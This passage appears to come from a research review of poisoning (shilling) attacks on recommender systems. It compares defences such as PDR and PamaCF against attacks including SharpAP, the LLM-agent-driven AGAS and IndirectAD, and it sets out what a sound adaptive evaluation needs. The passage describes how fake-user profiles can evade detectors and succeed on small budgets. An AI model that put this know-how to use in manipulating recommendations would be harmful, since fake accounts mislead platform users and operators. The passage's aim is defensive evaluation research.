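| YelpCHI | 0.3 | 24.5 / 23.5 / 22.7 | 33.5 / 26.1 / 24.0 |
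| YelpCHI | 1 | 30.2 / 26.5 / 25.2 | 70.1 / 33.9 / 30.9 |
| YelpCHI | 2 | 46.7 / 30.4 / 26.7 | 88.0 / 40.1 / 36.4 |
| Movies | 0.3 | 20.1 / 27.4 / 20.0 | 35.0 / 26.4 / 19.9 |
| Movies | 1 | 35.2 / 28.2 / 20.0 | 60.6 / 56.3 / 53.9 |
| Movies | 2 | 40.7 / 38.2 / 22.0 | 92.3 / 62.4 / 55.7 |

PDR did better than the detector with fixed labels in every row, though on YelpCHI the fixed-label detector already gave most of the protection. The choice of attack mattered far more on Movies than on YelpCHI. With 1 per cent fake users on Movies, PDR removed about 90 per cent of the exposure added by the DP attack, but only about 16 per cent of that added by MetaC. Testing with the DP attack alone would have made PDR look almost fully effective.

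Even the MetaC results may be too favourable to PDR, because Lai and colleagues did not optimise the attack again with PDR in place. The repair has therefore not been tested in the way that revealed GraphRfi's weakness.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

When an attacker optimises on a stand-in model, a defended model can look robust simply because it differs from the stand-in. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* addresses this with SharpAP, an attack that adapts sharpness-aware minimisation to find profiles that still work when the model's parameters shift.

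The paper's two training-time defences, APT and PamaCF, weakened both SharpAP and the older attacks, but even PamaCF only partly offset SharpAP's improvement over those attacks. On LightGCN with MovieLens-1M and no defence, the Rev attack put a target item in the top 10 for 1.86 per cent of users. Adding SharpAP raised this to 2.59 per cent, and PamaCF reduced it to 2.16 per cent. In five of six such comparisons, the attack with SharpAP did better against PamaCF than the older attack did against no defence. SharpAP uses an undefended stand-in model, so it is not adaptive, and an attacker who knew about PamaCF might do better still.

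Language-model agents can change an attack while it is under way. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents AGAS, in which one agent coordinates a group of fake users and adjusts their behaviour according to how the recommender responds. Against MF and similar models, AGAS put unpopular targets in 2.4 to 2.9 times as many top-10 lists as the best earlier attack. With BPR-trained MF on MovieLens-100K, the hit ratio was 4.0 per cent, compared with 1.4 for the best earlier attack and 0.2 with no attack. The study's research questions cover anomaly detectors but not robust training, so it is unclear how well APR or VAT would work against such an attack.

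Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, ask how few fake users an attack needs. Their method promotes the target item through another item that appeals more to the intended audience. On Amazon book data, ten fake accounts, or 0.1 per cent of users, gave the target a top-20 hit ratio of 1.14 per cent in a group with similar tastes, compared with zero for the Rev attack. That is only 12 hits in about 1,050 lists, judging by the percentages reported for this group, which are multiples of about 0.095. The hit ratio fell to 0.40 per cent when the audience was a random third of all users.

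Mao and colleagues also test whether detectors can find the fake users. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake user as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. An existing detector scored at most 0.22, which they describe as extremely low, but reversing its ranking would give at least 0.78. The result for AGAS was similar, with detectors classifying users correctly less than half the time. These scores do not show that the fake users are undetectable, because an operator who knew about either attack might be able to exploit such consistent errors.

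### What a sound adaptive test would need

The attacker should optimise against each defence separately. GCoAttack was adapted to TCD but not to the adversarial training that TCD was compared with, and Zhang and colleagues do not make clear whether VAT's competitor faced profiles designed against that competitor. Experimenters should also run the standard attacks and report the results of whichever attack does the most damage. This would have shown that the adaptive DP attack on VAT was weak.

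Testers need to retrain the defended model from scratch after adding the attacker's profiles. The attacker's own copy of the model changes along with the profiles during optimisation, so an attack that succeeds on that copy may fail on the model an operator would train. Lai and colleagues retrained after poisoning and repeated each experiment five times with different random starts.

Testing at a single budget can be misleading. With PDR on Movies, MetaC's hit ratio was 19.9 per cent at a budget of 0.3 per cent, close to the level without an attack, but 32.2 per cent at a budget of 0.5 per cent. On a platform with a million users, a budget of 1 per cent means 10,000 accounts and 0.05 per cent means 500, so tests should include budgets both above and well below the usual 1 per cent.

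The popularity of the target items affects both an attack's result and how to interpret it. On LightGCN with MovieLens-1M, the Rev attack with SharpAP raised the top-20 hit ratio of popular targets from 8.13 to 13.26 per cent and that of unpopular ones from 0.46 to 0.88 per cent. Popular targets gained about twelve times as many percentage points, but unpopular targets had the larger relative increase. Experimenters therefore need to report each group's hit ratio with the defence on but no attack, since some defences themselves change how often a model recommends unpopular items.
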